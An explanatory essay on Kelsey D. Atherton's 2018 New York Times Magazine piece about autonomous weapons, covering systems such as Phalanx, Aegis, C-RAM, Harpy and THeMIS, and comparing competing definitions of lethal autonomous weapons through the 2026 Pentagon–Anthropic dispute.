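# Kelsey D. Atherton's "Are Killer Robots the Future of War?" (New York Times Magazine, 2018)

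## What was the article, and who took notice of it?

*Are Killer Robots the Future of War?* is an explainer on autonomous weapons by Kelsey D. Atherton, an American journalist who covers military technology. The New York Times Magazine published it on 15 November 2018 with the subtitle "Parsing the Facts on Autonomous Weapons". Atherton interviewed five people for the article and wrote it for general readers as a series of questions and answers.

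Atherton had covered defence technology for more than five years when the article appeared. They began writing about it for Popular Science in February 2013 and were on the magazine's staff from October 2016 to September 2017, according to its profile page *Kelsey Atherton, Contributor, Tech*. In November 2018 they were a staff writer at C4ISRNET, a trade publication on military communications, sensors and computing, which ran a companion piece by Atherton on the same day as the Times article. *To understand autonomous weapons, think about electronic warfare* (2018) is about how radio jamming pushes armed forces towards machines that can work without contact with their operators.

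### Background

The Pentagon defines an autonomous weapon system as a weapon that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action. *Reining in Autonomous Weapons* (Idarand, 2023), an analysis for an Estonian think tank, gives this definition alongside the one the International Committee of the Red Cross adopted in 2021, which explains more of how such a weapon works. A person launches or switches on the weapon, and it strikes when its sensors detect something that matches a general "target profile", such as the outline of a tank or the emissions of a radar. That person may therefore not know exactly what it will hit, or when.

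People who debate these weapons usually classify them by how much control a person has. A weapon has a human in the loop if a person must approve each attack, and a human on the loop if it attacks by itself while a person watches and can stop it. The Pentagon's definition of autonomous weapons includes those with a human on the loop, even though a person can stop them.

States discuss the subject under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty on weapons that cause needless suffering or strike civilians indiscriminately. Formal talks on "lethal autonomous weapon systems", the diplomats' term for what campaigners call killer robots, began in 2017, about a year before the article came out. The expert group holding the talks works by consensus, so a few states can hold up the rest. States have not agreed on a definition of these weapons, and the group is still meeting this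 year, according to an agenda from the United Nations (2026).

Outside the conference room, the main pressure for a ban comes from the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations launched in 2013. It wants a treaty that prohibits fully autonomous weapons and keeps the use of force under "meaningful human control". People disagree about exactly what that phrase requires.

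### The shooting on the border

Atherton opens with an invented incident on the border between Estonia and Russia. On a freezing day, soldiers from both countries are on routine patrol, and each patrol has a tracked robot with a machine gun and optics that can recognise people and vehicles. As the patrols draw close to each other on rough ground, an Estonian soldier trips and his rifle goes off. The Russian robot detects the shots, and its software classes them as an attack. Within a second, both robots turn their guns on people and fire. A dozen soldiers are killed or injured, and the two governments have to deal with the aftermath and may blame each other.

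Nothing in Atherton's story malfunctions. The sensors pick up a real gunshot and the guns hit what the software aims them at, but the software mistakes a stumble for an ambush because it either has no way to tell them apart or doesn't use one. A nervous human soldier could make the same mistake, but the machines act on it faster. Soldiers are standing right beside both machines, yet nobody can notice the error, understand it and reach for a switch in under a second. If the scenario is realistic, a human on the loop is not much of a safeguard at close range.

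Atherton gives a reason for the Russian robot to fire, but none for the Estonian one, which starts shooting within the same second. Perhaps it is responding to the Russian robot, or its software has made a similar misreading. The scenario also requires both armies to have already allowed their robots to shoot at people without human approval. Governments would have to make that decision, however good the sensors and software become.

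### THeMIS in 2018

The scenario is based on a real machine, THeMIS (Tracked Hybrid Modular Infantry System), from the Estonian company Milrem Robotics. Atherton had already written about it for Popular Science. That article, *This Estonian Tankette Is A Modular Body For War Robots*, described a low, tracked platform that could carry cargo, a stretcher, a bomb-disposal arm or a gun. An operator could drive it remotely, or it could follow a particular person or be "somewhat autonomous".

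Morrison (2018) reported in *UK AUTONOMOUS WARRIOR 18 ~ TheMIS Armed Robot* that Milrem's vehicle had passed live-fire tests with three different remote weapon stations, turrets that an operator aims and fires from a distance. It was about 2.4 metres long and 1.1 metres high, weighed 1,450 kilograms and could carry another 750. It ran for eight to ten hours with the diesel engine and 30 to 90 minutes on battery alone. The British Army was testing it on Salisbury Plain in roughly the same weeks that the Times article appeared. Morrison relays press reports that a soldier plotted locations for it on a tablet and could steer it with a joystick, and that a laser was used instead of live rounds.

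In the article, Atherton calls THeMIS a human-controlled system "for now" and adds that Milrem insists it will stay that way. Atherton also argues that the components were in place for a machine that could identify likely combatants and target them on its own. The cameras, the turret and the target-tracking software did exist, but tracking software only keeps a gun trained on a moving object. Working out whether that object is an enemy soldier, a border guard on a routine walk or a farmer is much harder, and the components for that task were a good deal less complete than Atherton suggests.

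Idarand reports that in the CCW talks, Estonia's diplomats wanted to judge a weapon by the functions that people hand over to it, above all selecting and attacking targets, and to give less weight to autonomy in navigation or mobility. By that measure, the THeMIS of 2018 was a partly self-driving vehicle with a remote-controlled gun on top. Three months after the article, Milrem showed a version with two anti-tank missiles and a machine gun, and still described the vehicle as tele-operated (Widlund 2019, *IDEX 2019*).

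Milrem has since repeated its assurance. In its undated *Policy of Ethical Development of Systems with Intelligent Functions*, Milrem Robotics prohibits the development of any system that can fire a weapon without meaningful human control, and asks clients and partners to commit to the same principle. In an interview with Barone for *The Continuing Evolutions of UGVs* (2022), Milrem's chief executive, Kuldar Väärsi, said that "weapons will always remain fully under human control" and that AI only helped the vehicle move around. Väärsi also thought that people had stopped seeing armed ground vehicles as killer robots. These are a manufacturer's promises about its own product, and they rely on a term that Idarand considers too vague to settle much. Still, they match what outsiders saw of the vehicle in 2018 and 2019.

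### What became of it

In its first years in the field, the vehicle mostly did routine work. Rovery (2019), in *Xponential 2019*, reported that THeMIS had gone to Mali with Estonian soldiers. Ukraine has used it since 2022, and the defence publisher Janes (2025) lists its jobs there as transport, evacuating the wounded, demining and support for combat engineers, none of which requires a gun. Milrem's first armed vehicle for Ukraine came later, and in August 2025 Janes reported live-fire trials there with a grenade launcher accurate at up to 1,100 metres.

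Combat-zone robots are now growing in number. Sprenger (2026), in *Dutch plant for combat-zone robots offers fresh supply pipeline for Ukraine*, reported in June that Milrem and a Dutch partner had opened an assembly line for Milrem's robots in the Netherlands, whose government has pledged more than 100 of them to Ukraine.

The first signs of a THeMIS that might do more of its own shooting appeared the same month. A Ukrainian brigade posted a video of an anti-aircraft robot engaging an aerial target in training. Auto24's *Роботы выходят на дежурство в ПВО* (2026) describes the system as able to detect, track and destroy targets automatically, and identifies the vehicle as a THeMIS from its Milrem logo. Separately, Janes (2026) reported that the Ukrainian company Frontline Robotics was testing a shotgun turret meant to engage drones "with as much autonomy as possible".

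Neither outlet makes clear whether an operator still approves each shot. Idarand warns that manufacturers tend to exaggerate autonomy, and that outsiders can rarely verify whether a weapon selected its own target or a person did it by remote control. The targets here are also drones, unlike the dozen soldiers in Atherton's snow scene. But Milrem's policy, as written, makes no exception for guns that shoot at machines. If these turrets do fire on their own, the company would have to say that an operator's ability to switch the gun off counts as meaningful human control. The border scenario shows why someone might not accept that. Atherton's qualifier "for now" seems sensible.

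### Six questions, five interviewees

After the opening, Atherton organises the article around six questions, which cover how new these weapons are, how they would work, the arguments for and against them, and whether machines may decide to kill. Atherton treats this last issue as central, asking when militaries can and should "delegate the decision to take a human life to machines", and notes that planners, officials, human rights organisations and ethicists have not reached a consensus.

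The five people whom Atherton interviewed were:

- Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, the second-highest post in the Pentagon, and by then at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. (The companion piece gives his old job as undersecretary, which is a slip.)
- Paul Scharre, of the same think tank, a former Army Ranger who served in Iraq and Afghanistan. The introduction to a talk in Carnegie Council's *Army of None* (2018), named after Scharre's book on autonomous weapons, credits him with a part in creating the US military's guidelines on them.
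- Tony Cerri, who had worked on data science and simulation for the US Army.
- Pauline Shanks Kaurin, a philosopher who teaches military ethics at the US Naval War College.
- Mary Wareham, of Human Rights Watch, then the coordinator of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. The Center for Public Integrity, a non-profit newsroom, describes her as one of the leading activists on the issue.

Four of the five come from American defence institutions, and one is a campaigner. This is a strong list for a reader who wants to know how the US military thinks about autonomy. Someone who helped to shape the Pentagon's rules can explain what they are for, and someone who ran much of the department knows what its leaders worry about. The four don't necessarily favour the weapons, since an ethicist at a war college may have as many doubts as a campaigner.

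The gaps in the list are mostly in geography and law. In the first few paragraphs, Atherton names Russia, China, Britain and Israel as countries that are developing or already using weapons of this kind, but none of the five people on the list speaks for any of them. The list also has no CCW diplomat, nobody from the Red Cross, no specialist in the law of war, and no civilian computer scientist who could say how well machines recognise people in snow. Wareham is the only one of the five who makes the case for a ban.

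The article's oddest omission is the Estonians, given where the story is set. Estonia is a small country on Russia's border with its own military robotics industry, and as Idarand explains, it holds that existing humanitarian law is enough and that the world needs no new treaty on autonomous weapons. Including that position would have usefully complicated the story, because readers of the opening scene could easily assume that the people living nearest to it would be the first to want a ban.

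### Reception

The only record of the article's reception is three notices from its first two days, two of them from organisations with a stake in the piece.

C4ISRNET put out a press release on the day of publication, *C4ISRNET’s Kelsey Atherton published in New York Times Magazine*, in which Gildea (2018) summarised the article and said that the magazine had invited Atherton to write. She also presented the invitation as proof of C4ISRNET's "market influence", which is a promotional claim. The Center for a New American Security listed the article on its website under the same date, with the first three paragraphs and the names of Work and Scharre. It did the same for Atherton's companion piece, which also quotes both men, so the listing was probably a routine record of staff appearances in the press.

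The third notice came from Small Wars Journal, a website on irregular warfare with no visible connection to the article. Early on 16 November it posted the first two paragraphs of Atherton's text with a link to the rest, without comment. People in the defence world evidently saw the article, but none of the three notices praises or disputes its arguments, so they are not evidence that it influenced anyone.

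## What could existing weapons already do without a human decision?

The opening scene lies in the near future, but Atherton's answer to the first question, how new the technology is, goes back to the Cold War. Weapons that can identify and acquire targets on their own, Atherton writes, have existed "in basic form for several decades". That is right, and if anything a little cautious. Work (2021), in *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities*, starts the American history in May 1943 with Fido, an air-dropped torpedo that picked up the sound of German submarines and homed in on it. (This is the same Robert Work whom Atherton interviewed.)

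Work describes an attack as a sequence of detecting a target, identifying it, choosing what to hit first, and firing. Every weapon in Atherton's article automates some of those steps. They differ in when in the sequence a person acts, and in how much that person knows at the time about what the weapon will hit.

### Phalanx and Aegis

Phalanx is a radar-guided 20 mm Gatling gun on a warship that shoots down missiles and aircraft that have got past the fleet's other defences. The U.S. Navy first installed one in 1980. According to the Navy's fact file *MK 15* (2021), the gun searches for, detects, evaluates, tracks and fires at a target, then checks whether it has destroyed it, all by itself. It fires 4,500 rounds a minute at missiles and holds 1,550, enough for about 20 seconds of firing.

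The crew chooses the mode before any of this happens. Michael Horowitz, a professor who oversaw the Pentagon office that rewrote its policy on autonomous weapons, said this year in an interview with Schneider, *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, that an operator can "flip on the algorithm" when too many missiles are coming in. After that, nobody approves individual shots. Defense One's *Drone defenses will need to act first, ask later, commander says* (2025) also reports that the current Phalanx shoots without human permission.

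Aegis, the command system that links a ship's radar to its missiles, does a similar job at longer range. The first ship to carry it entered service in 1983. The U.S. Navy's *AEGIS Weapon System* (2021) describes a single system "from detection to kill", with a radar that can track more than 100 targets while it guides missiles towards them. Operators normally take part in the attack, but Work told Atherton that Aegis also has "a totally automatic setting" in which, after a person pushes the button, "the machine makes all the decisions". Work's later paper confirms this and adds that the crew can quickly take back control, which matters most when friendly aircraft are nearby. Aegis therefore has a human on the loop in automatic mode.

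Both systems were built in response to Soviet missiles. Atherton writes that Soviet doctrine relied on overwhelming American ships with up to 60 cruise missiles at once, and Work says that people in a ship's combat information centre could not rank that many in time. If 60 missiles arrived over two minutes, a crew handling them one by one would have two seconds for each.

Other accounts support this reason, though none gives the figure of 60. Rear Admiral Tom Druggan, then in charge of Aegis missile defence, said in CSIS's *Maritime Security Dialogue*, a talk at a Washington think tank, that the Navy built Aegis to defend carriers against many cruise missiles arriving almost at once. A U.S. Naval Institute analysis (1982) describes a Soviet doctrine of striking from several directions with every available weapon to overwhelm the defences. *How the Soviets planned to go to war with America's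 navy* (Roggeveen, 2014) relays a former Soviet officer's account of a plan to send 100 missile-armed bombers against one carrier group, expecting to lose half of them. Sixty missiles at once seems plausible, and may even be low.

The automatic setting has led to friendly fire at least once in war. On 25 February 1991, off Kuwait, the battleship USS Missouri released chaff, a cloud of decoy material that confuses radar. The Phalanx on a nearby frigate, USS Jarrett, was in automatic mode and fired at the cloud. About four rounds hit the Missouri, but nobody was hurt. The U.S. Department of Defense's *TAB H -- Friendly-fire Incidents* calls this a malfunction and places it during a real Iraqi missile attack. TWZ's *Battleship Missouri’s Sailors Brace For Incoming Missiles In Intense Desert Storm Video* places it later that day, after a British ship mistook smoke on the shore for a missile launch.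 If TWZ is right, the episode resembles Atherton's border scenario, because people raised a false alarm and a gun that needed no permission fired at the wrong target.

A human decision had a much worse result in 1988, when the USS Vincennes, an Aegis cruiser, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people on board. Work blames the commanders' cognitive overload and thinks better automation to process the data might have prevented the shooting.

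### The button on C-RAM

C-RAM (Counter-Rocket, Artillery and Mortar) adapted the shipboard Phalanx gun for use on land to protect American bases in Iraq. Radars detect a rocket or mortar shell in flight, and the system works out where it will land and sounds an alarm so that soldiers can take cover. In Atherton's account, the gun tracks and destroys the shell once an operator presses a button. Kenney's Army article, *C-RAM transforms defense tactics* (2012), also describes "a human operator certifying the target" before the gun fires hundreds of rounds, which explode in the air so that they don't fall on people below.

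The article's date for C-RAM is misleading. Atherton writes that the Army developed it when rocket and mortar attacks threatened American bases in Iraq in 2003. That year can only date the attacks. Bloodsworth (2009), in *Counter-Rocket, Artillery, Mortar (C-RAM) Delivers on Promises and Saves Lives*, a presentation from the Army office that ran the programme, gives this timeline:

- June 2004: commanders in Iraq ask for a system to destroy mortar rounds.
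- November 2004: first test.
- February 2005: the warning system starts to reach bases.
- April 2005: the Army approves the gun and begins to field it.
- March 2006: first interception in combat.

The Pentagon test office's report for 2006, *Counter-Rocket, Artillery, Mortar (C-RAM)*, gives the same account of the request and the warning system, and dates the gun's arrival at its first base to May 2005. Bloodsworth notes that the interception in March 2006 was the first in combat for any Phalanx. Ships had carried the gun for 26 years by then.

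Atherton also describes C-RAM as a cannon, but the cannon is only one part of the system. By March 2009, 15 bases had the warning system, and only three of those had guns. The gun also doesn't stop everything. Defense Daily reported that when attackers fired five rockets at Kabul airport in August 2021, C-RAM shot down one. Three of the others landed outside the airfield, so it didn't necessarily miss four times.

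The same gun needs a button on land but not at sea, probably because of its surroundings. A base has friendly aircraft overhead and often a town nearby, and the test office lists avoiding harm to both among C-RAM's aims. Defense One points out that a ship in open water is unlikely to hit bystanders. If that is the reason, the Army chose to require a human decision in C-RAM and could choose otherwise. Lieutenant General Sean Gainey, who leads American missile defence, said in August 2025 that future defences against drones should identify a threat and select the weapon by themselves. Gainey argued that swarms will soon be too large for current defences: "We will push the boundaries on that, because we have to." Work made the same argument about Soviet missiles, which cost more than drones.

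### Missiles that find their own target

The article is less accurate on offensive weapons. Atherton writes that American planners "experimented" in the 1980s and 1990s with Harpoon and Tomahawk missiles that could identify targets independently, and that both missiles are in use today with human oversight.

The U.S. Navy introduced Harpoon in 1977 as the basic anti-ship missile for the whole fleet, according to a Navy fact file (2021). The crew enters the expected position of an enemy ship and launches the missile, which flies low towards that position, switches on its own radar at a set distance, and locks on to a ship. *Boeing (McDonnell Douglas) AGM/RGM/UGM-84 Harpoon* describes a second mode in which the crew fires the missile in the enemy ship's general direction and leaves the radar to find a target. In both modes, the last human decision is the launch, and the missile attacks whatever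 its radar locks on to.

In December 1988, during an exercise off Hawaii, a Navy jet fired an unarmed practice Harpoon at an empty hulk, but the missile locked on to an Indian merchant ship, the Jag Vivek, which no one had chosen to hit. One crewman died, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1988). The Los Angeles Times' *Freighter in Restricted Waters When Hit by Missile, Navy Says* (1988) reported that the Navy said the ship was in restricted waters. The ship's captain replied that he was on a course the Navy had given him and had been told he was clear of the danger area.

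The anti-ship Tomahawk could do more on its own. It used a modified Harpoon guidance system, according to a Navy training text, *Tomahawk*, but it flew much farther, so its target had more time to move. At three-quarters of the speed of sound, a missile takes about half an hour to cover 300 miles, and in that time a ship at 30 knots can travel 18 miles in any direction. The ship could then be anywhere in roughly a thousand square miles of sea. If the missile found nothing on arrival, it flew a search pattern over this area.

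Work's own paper corrects the article's account of the Tomahawk. The Navy fielded the anti-ship version in the early 1980s, never used it in combat and later withdrew it. An article from the U.S. Naval Institute explains that the fleet could not yet identify ships several hundred miles away. The Tomahawk in use in 2018 was the land-attack version, which flies to a location that people have programmed in. Paul Scharre, another of the interviewees, makes this point later in Atherton's article.

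Atherton leaves out a better example from the period, the CAPTOR mine, fielded in 1979. It was anchored in deep water, where it detected a submarine by sonar, classified it and released a torpedo at it. Once the Navy had switched the mine on, it needed no further human decision. Work considers the risk of a mistake very low, because there were no civilians under the sea and the crews of friendly submarines knew where the mines were.

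The Pentagon was warier on land. In the 1990s it developed and successfully tested LOCAAS, a small flying weapon that could search 62 square miles for missile launchers and destroy whatever matched its library of targets. The Pentagon never fielded it because leaders feared it would hit the wrong thing. A radio link to a person would have helped, but Work notes that it would have added cost and new vulnerabilities.

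Israel did produce a similar weapon, the Harpy. Atherton describes it as a loitering munition, a drone that flies over an area by itself, looks for enemy radar signals and crashes into a radar with an explosive charge. Israel sold some to China in the late 1990s, which caused friction with the United States. A person decides where and when to launch a Harpy, but it may destroy a radar that nobody knew about beforehand. Older radar-homing missiles also work without supervision after launch, and Horowitz worries that the radar they hit may be on top of a school or a hospital.

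Atherton writes that Britain and Israel use weapons that can seek and attack a radar, vehicle or ship without a human making the immediate decision to fire. Britain's Brimstone missile is presumably the one for vehicles, but it appears only in a caption to photos of a strike on an Islamic State truck in Iraq. It is unclear from the caption whether the missile or the aircrew picked out the truck.

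### CODE and the thin radio link

The newest American project in the article is CODE (Collaborative Operations in Denied Environment), run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. CODE is software that lets a group of drones work as a team under one supervisor. It is meant for targets that move, such as mobile missile launchers, whose coordinates nobody can enter in advance. The supervisor sets the mission, and the drones search the area together, adjust as they go and find the targets. Scharre told Atherton that CODE "is not intended to create autonomous weapons".

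The companion piece explains why anyone would want drones to work like this. Atherton argues that American pilots could fly drones from the other side of the world only because nobody was jamming the signal, and that future opponents will jam it. A drone's sensors can collect plenty of data, but a jammed or crowded radio link can't carry it back to the pilot, so the drone has to do more of the work on board and the pilot becomes a supervisor.

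According to Scharre, CODE's developers should count on no more than 50 kilobits per second for sending data back to the human commander, perhaps enough for a snapshot every other second. Two seconds at that rate is 100 kilobits, so each picture can take up 12.5 kilobytes, about the size of a small, blurry web image. A person could probably tell a truck from a building in it. Flying the drone from these pictures would be harder, since at 100 kilometres an hour it covers about 56 metres between pictures. If several drones share the link, each sends pictures even less often.

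Neither of Atherton's articles makes clear whether the supervisor has to approve each attack. A small picture is enough for a supervisor to approve or reject an attack, so CODE could keep a human in the loop while the link holds. The difficulty comes if the link drops just after a drone has found its target, because the drone can then either break off or attack without an answer.

### Jamming in Ukraine

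Horowitz told Schneider that Russian jamming constantly cut Ukrainian pilots off from the explosive drones they were steering into targets, so some Ukrainian weapons now have what he calls last-mile autonomy. If the link fails in the last kilometre, software trained to recognise certain kinds of target takes over and completes the attack. This is good evidence for Atherton's argument, which he made more than three years before Russia's full-scale invasion.

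This autonomy is limited, though. A pilot flies the drone most of the way and may well have chosen the target before the link fails. After that, the pilot can no longer call off the attack.

Drones can also resist jamming without autonomy. Ukrainians have worked on steering them through fibre-optic cables, which can run for kilometres and which radio signals can't jam.

Jamming makes remote control by radio harder, and armed forces can respond with either software or cables. A cable lets the pilot keep full control to the end, but Horowitz notes that somebody can cut it.

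Most drones in Ukraine still need a lot of people. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a mid-2026 analysis, estimates that a single strike with a pilot-steered drone takes three to six people, including a pilot, someone watching the sensors and a commander who decides on the attack. Ukraine uses hundreds of thousands of drones a month, and drones carry out about 80 percent of strike missions on both sides. CSIS sees software as the only solution to the resulting shortage of people, which would create pressure for autonomy even without jamming.

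### What is in the field now

CSIS finds that automatic target recognition and help with navigation are already routine in Ukraine, but that nobody has fielded full autonomy from search to strike. It counts a drone as fully autonomous only if a person can give it a goal and it then plans its route, navigates without GPS, finds and identifies the target and chooses how to attack it. Harpoon and Harpy do much less than that, but they can still hit something that no person picked out, so the finding doesn't mean that every weapon now in use needs a human decision.

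According to CSIS, Russia has come closest to fielding a fully autonomous weapon, with a drone called the V2U, but the paper is inconsistent about how close. It first describes the V2U as "fully autonomous" while denying that anyone has fielded a truly autonomous weapon, and later states that Russia is "already fielding fully autonomous systems in Ukraine". The later claim appears in a passage urging the American military to start experimenting, and CSIS describes no particular attack in which a V2U chose its own target, so the earlier, more cautious statement is safer to rely on.

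The Pentagon is meanwhile reorganising around drones. *Hegseth plans 'Autonomous Warfare Command'* (Peniston, 2026) reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans on 30 September 2026 for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would be the military's twelfth combatant command. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a memo of 30 November sets 1 October 2027 as the date for it to begin initial operations. A new combatant command needs legislation, but according to the memo, Hegseth can delegate existing powers if Congress doesn't act. Despite its name, the command's mission, as Vincent quotes it, is to build "scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities" quickly, which would also cover drones controlled by human pilots.

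## What did the article count as a lethal autonomous weapon?

The article relies on Robert Work's definition of an autonomous weapon, which is much narrower than the Pentagon's. In Atherton's summary, Work considers a weapon truly autonomous if it "decides everything about who and what it destroys once a human has unleashed it". Work's example is a weapon that surveys a battlefield, concludes that one tank is probably the command tank, and attacks it. Several weapons that armed forces fielded in the 1970s and 1980s meet the Pentagon's definition, but Atherton writes about lethal autonomous weapons as something still to come because the article uses Work's.

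The summary is broader than the example because it also fits Phalanx, which decides everything about what it destroys once a crew switches it to automatic. Work describes Aegis in automatic mode in nearly the same terms. The command-tank weapon goes further because it has to interpret a battle and identify the most important tank. Work presumably meant that ability to be the dividing line, since otherwise true autonomous weapons would have already existed for almost 40 years when the article appeared.

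Britain's defence ministry used a similar definition in 2011, describing autonomous systems as able to understand "higher level intent and direction". *So Just What Is a Killer Robot*, published by the US Air Force's Air University, objects that this comes close to requiring general artificial intelligence, and that hardly any state would develop such a weapon. A government that uses such a definition can oppose autonomous weapons without giving anything up.

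### The Pentagon, Wareham and the Red Cross

Atherton never mentions Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's 2012 policy on autonomy in weapons. This is surprising because Paul Scharre, whom Atherton interviewed, led the working group that drafted it, according to the introduction to Scharre (2023). Under the version in force in 2018, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), a weapon is autonomous if, once activated, it can "select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator", regardless of how intelligent it is. Gubrud (2015), who criticises other parts of the directive, calls this definition "actually quite helpful" because it avoids arguments about free will.

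The Pentagon calls a weapon semi-autonomous if it is meant to attack only "individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected. It uses these categories to decide which weapons need an extra review by senior officials. Lawfare points out that the directive doesn't ban any type of weapon, although people inside and outside the Pentagon have often believed it does.

In the article, Mary Wareham names two functions that she says must stay under human control: the "identification and selection of targets" and "the use of force against them, lethal or otherwise". She doesn't define a weapon, and she is flexible about the standard of control, which she gives as "meaningful, or appropriate, or adequate, or necessary human control". Her answer on a particular weapon therefore depends on how much control is enough.

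The Red Cross definition, as Idarand gives it, depends on whether the weapon strikes whatever its sensors match to a general "target profile".

### Four weapons

The table applies the wording of each standard to the same four weapons, taking Work's definition in the narrow sense of the command-tank example.

| Weapon | Work | Pentagon | Wareham's two functions | Red Cross |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phalanx in automatic mode | Not autonomous | Autonomous, with a supervisor | The gun performs both, but the crew can stop it | Autonomous |
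| Harpy, searching an area for any radar | Not autonomous | Autonomous | The drone performs both | Autonomous |
| Drone that completes its attack after losing its link | Not autonomous | Semi-autonomous if the pilot chose the target | The pilot selects, but can't call off the attack | Not autonomous if the pilot chose the target |
| Weapon that chooses the command tank | Autonomous | Autonomous, unless an operator chose that group of tanks | The weapon performs both | Probably autonomous in either case |

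The technology is old only if Phalanx and Harpy count as lethal autonomous weapons. They do under the Pentagon and Red Cross definitions, because no operator picks the individual missile that Phalanx shoots at or the radar that Harpy attacks. They don't count by the standard of Work's example, because neither has to understand a battle. Michael Horowitz told Schneider that about 40 militaries have deployed autonomous weapons since the early 1980s, which only makes sense under a broad definition.

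The Pentagon, however, treats the two differently. It exempts weapons like Phalanx from the senior review because a crew supervises them and they defend ships or bases against sudden or massed attacks. The 2012 version of its policy did not exempt weapons that select people as targets. An American weapon like Harpy would need approval from three senior officials before development and again before fielding.

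The same Harpy would be a semi-autonomous weapon if its crew sent it against a particular radar they had already found. An article from the Council on Foreign Relations draws this distinction too, excluding loitering munitions from the Pentagon's definition if they wait for the right moment to hit a target that a person has picked.

A drone whose signal is jammed remains semi-autonomous while it finishes attacking the target its pilot chose. If its software finds a new target, it becomes an autonomous weapon, even though its hardware is the same. The Pentagon anticipated this in 2012 and required designers to ensure that a semi-autonomous weapon on an unmanned vehicle would not pick new targets after losing communications.

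The oddest result is that Work's model of a true lethal autonomous weapon, one that finds and destroys the command tank in a formation, could face less scrutiny than an American Harpy. The 2012 directive didn't define a "specific target group", but its replacement, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), does. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as one, but a model of tank does not. The Pentagon also allows semi-autonomous weapons to carry out tasks such as "prioritizing selected targets". If a commander picked the formation, the Pentagon could therefore class the weapon as semi-autonomous, and it would not need the senior review if it had no other mode.

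Work even introduces the command-tank weapon as a "fire-and-forget weapon", meaning one that needs no guidance after launch. The Pentagon lists such weapons as semi-autonomous if operators use tactics that make the seeker likely to detect only the targets they chose. Gubrud's main complaint in 2015 was that the semi-autonomous label allows weapons to go ahead, including those intended to kill people. That complaint might apply to the command-tank weapon.

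These categories also depend on what people intend, so nobody can classify a weapon just by watching it. The Navy meant to hit a particular hulk with the Harpoon that struck the Jag Vivek, so under the directive the missile would be a semi-autonomous weapon that hit the wrong target. The directive doesn't cover mines, even one like CAPTOR that attacks submarines on its own.

### Has a human always decided?

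Atherton writes that using a lethal weapon against combatants "has always been a decision made by a human being", and that this may soon change. Later in the same paragraph, Atherton reports that Britain and Israel already use missiles and drones that attack "without a human command triggering the immediate decision to fire", but doesn't explain how this is consistent with the first claim.

The easiest way to reconcile them is to stress the word "immediate". Nobody approves the strike when it happens, but somebody decided earlier to launch the weapon. An article on myths about autonomy in War on the Rocks, an online defence magazine, likewise places human judgement in "authorizing force before a weapon is deployed". According to the article, talk of humans in or on the loop wrongly implies constant oversight, which even conventional weapons don't have. Horowitz makes the related legal point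 that a person has to be responsible for a use of force, whether the weapon is a bow and arrow or an autonomous drone.

This reading lets Atherton's claim about the past stand but undermines the prediction. Somebody would also launch the command-tank weapon, so if launching counts as making the decision, humans will still be making it in the future Atherton describes, and the predicted change won't happen. To support both claims, the article would need to identify a kind of human decision that is made with Harpy but not with the command-tank weapon, and it doesn't.

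The person's knowledge at launch doesn't distinguish the two cases either. Someone who launches a Harpy knows it will attack a radar, but perhaps not which one, while someone who launches the command-tank weapon at a formation knows it will attack a tank in that formation. The second person arguably knows more, even though the command-tank weapon selects its target in a more sophisticated way.

An attack in Ukraine is a harder test of what the article counted as a lethal autonomous weapon. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026) reports in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* that ten drones struck a field near Bakhmut two years earlier and killed at least two combatants. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker, said that AI had identified the targets: "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead". Castellanos-Jankiewicz calls this "lethal targeting without human intervention"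 and says it was probably the first time autonomous drones killed people.

Someone chose the field and launched the drones, so a human made the decision if launching is what counts. The drones were autonomous under the Pentagon's definition because no operator selected the people they hit. They probably were not autonomous under Work's definition, since a weapon that attacks everything in an area doesn't have to determine which target matters. Whether this was a "first" therefore depends heavily on the definition.

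The launch reading also leaves open how long a decision to launch remains valid. The Pentagon partly answers this by requiring a weapon to complete its attack within a time and area that fit the commander's intentions, or else stop or ask an operator. The 2012 version of this requirement mentioned only time. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, describes a case that the requirement doesn't settle. A brigade launches a drone swarm at a tank formation that a reconnaissance aircraft spotted 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered by the time the swarm arrives. Tan finds it unclear whether the swarm may hunt them one by one, and whether the commander would be responsible if it broke the law of war by doing so.

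### The argument over words in 2026

The definitions became a public issue this year in a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, the American maker of the AI model Claude. The Pentagon wanted to use AI for "all lawful purposes", according to Modern Diplomacy's *What Happens When the US Military Puts AI in Charge* (2026). Anthropic refused to give it unrestricted access to Claude, citing concerns about mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In March the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, which barred it from business with the government and its contractors, according to NTD's *Trump Issues Memo to Accelerate AI Use for National Security*.

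Horowitz objected to the phrase "fully autonomous weapons", "because nobody knows what they mean". He did not object to Anthropic's position on weapons, which he took to be that large language models aren't suitable for them. Depending on what the phrase means, Anthropic was objecting either to any weapon that selects its own targets, which includes 1980s ship defences, or to something like Work's command-tank weapon, which may not exist yet. Horowitz also said that, as far as he knew, the Pentagon had not been asking for weapons that run on language models.

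The Pentagon's definition requires only that no operator intervenes, so a distant computer could choose the targets over a working data link with no person involved. This weakens Horowitz's suggestion that a model available only through the cloud almost by definition can't power an autonomous weapon, because such a weapon works without a data link. His practical argument is stronger, since a weapon built for places where the enemy jams signals can't depend on the cloud.

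In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Autonomous Weapons Debate (Still) Has a Definition Problem*, published in October, Horowitz and Lauren Kahn argue that the dispute was partly about the difference between the company's term and the Pentagon's. They propose asking how autonomous a weapon is rather than whether it is autonomous. That would suit Harpy and the jammed drone well, but a law or contract still needs a threshold for when its rules apply.

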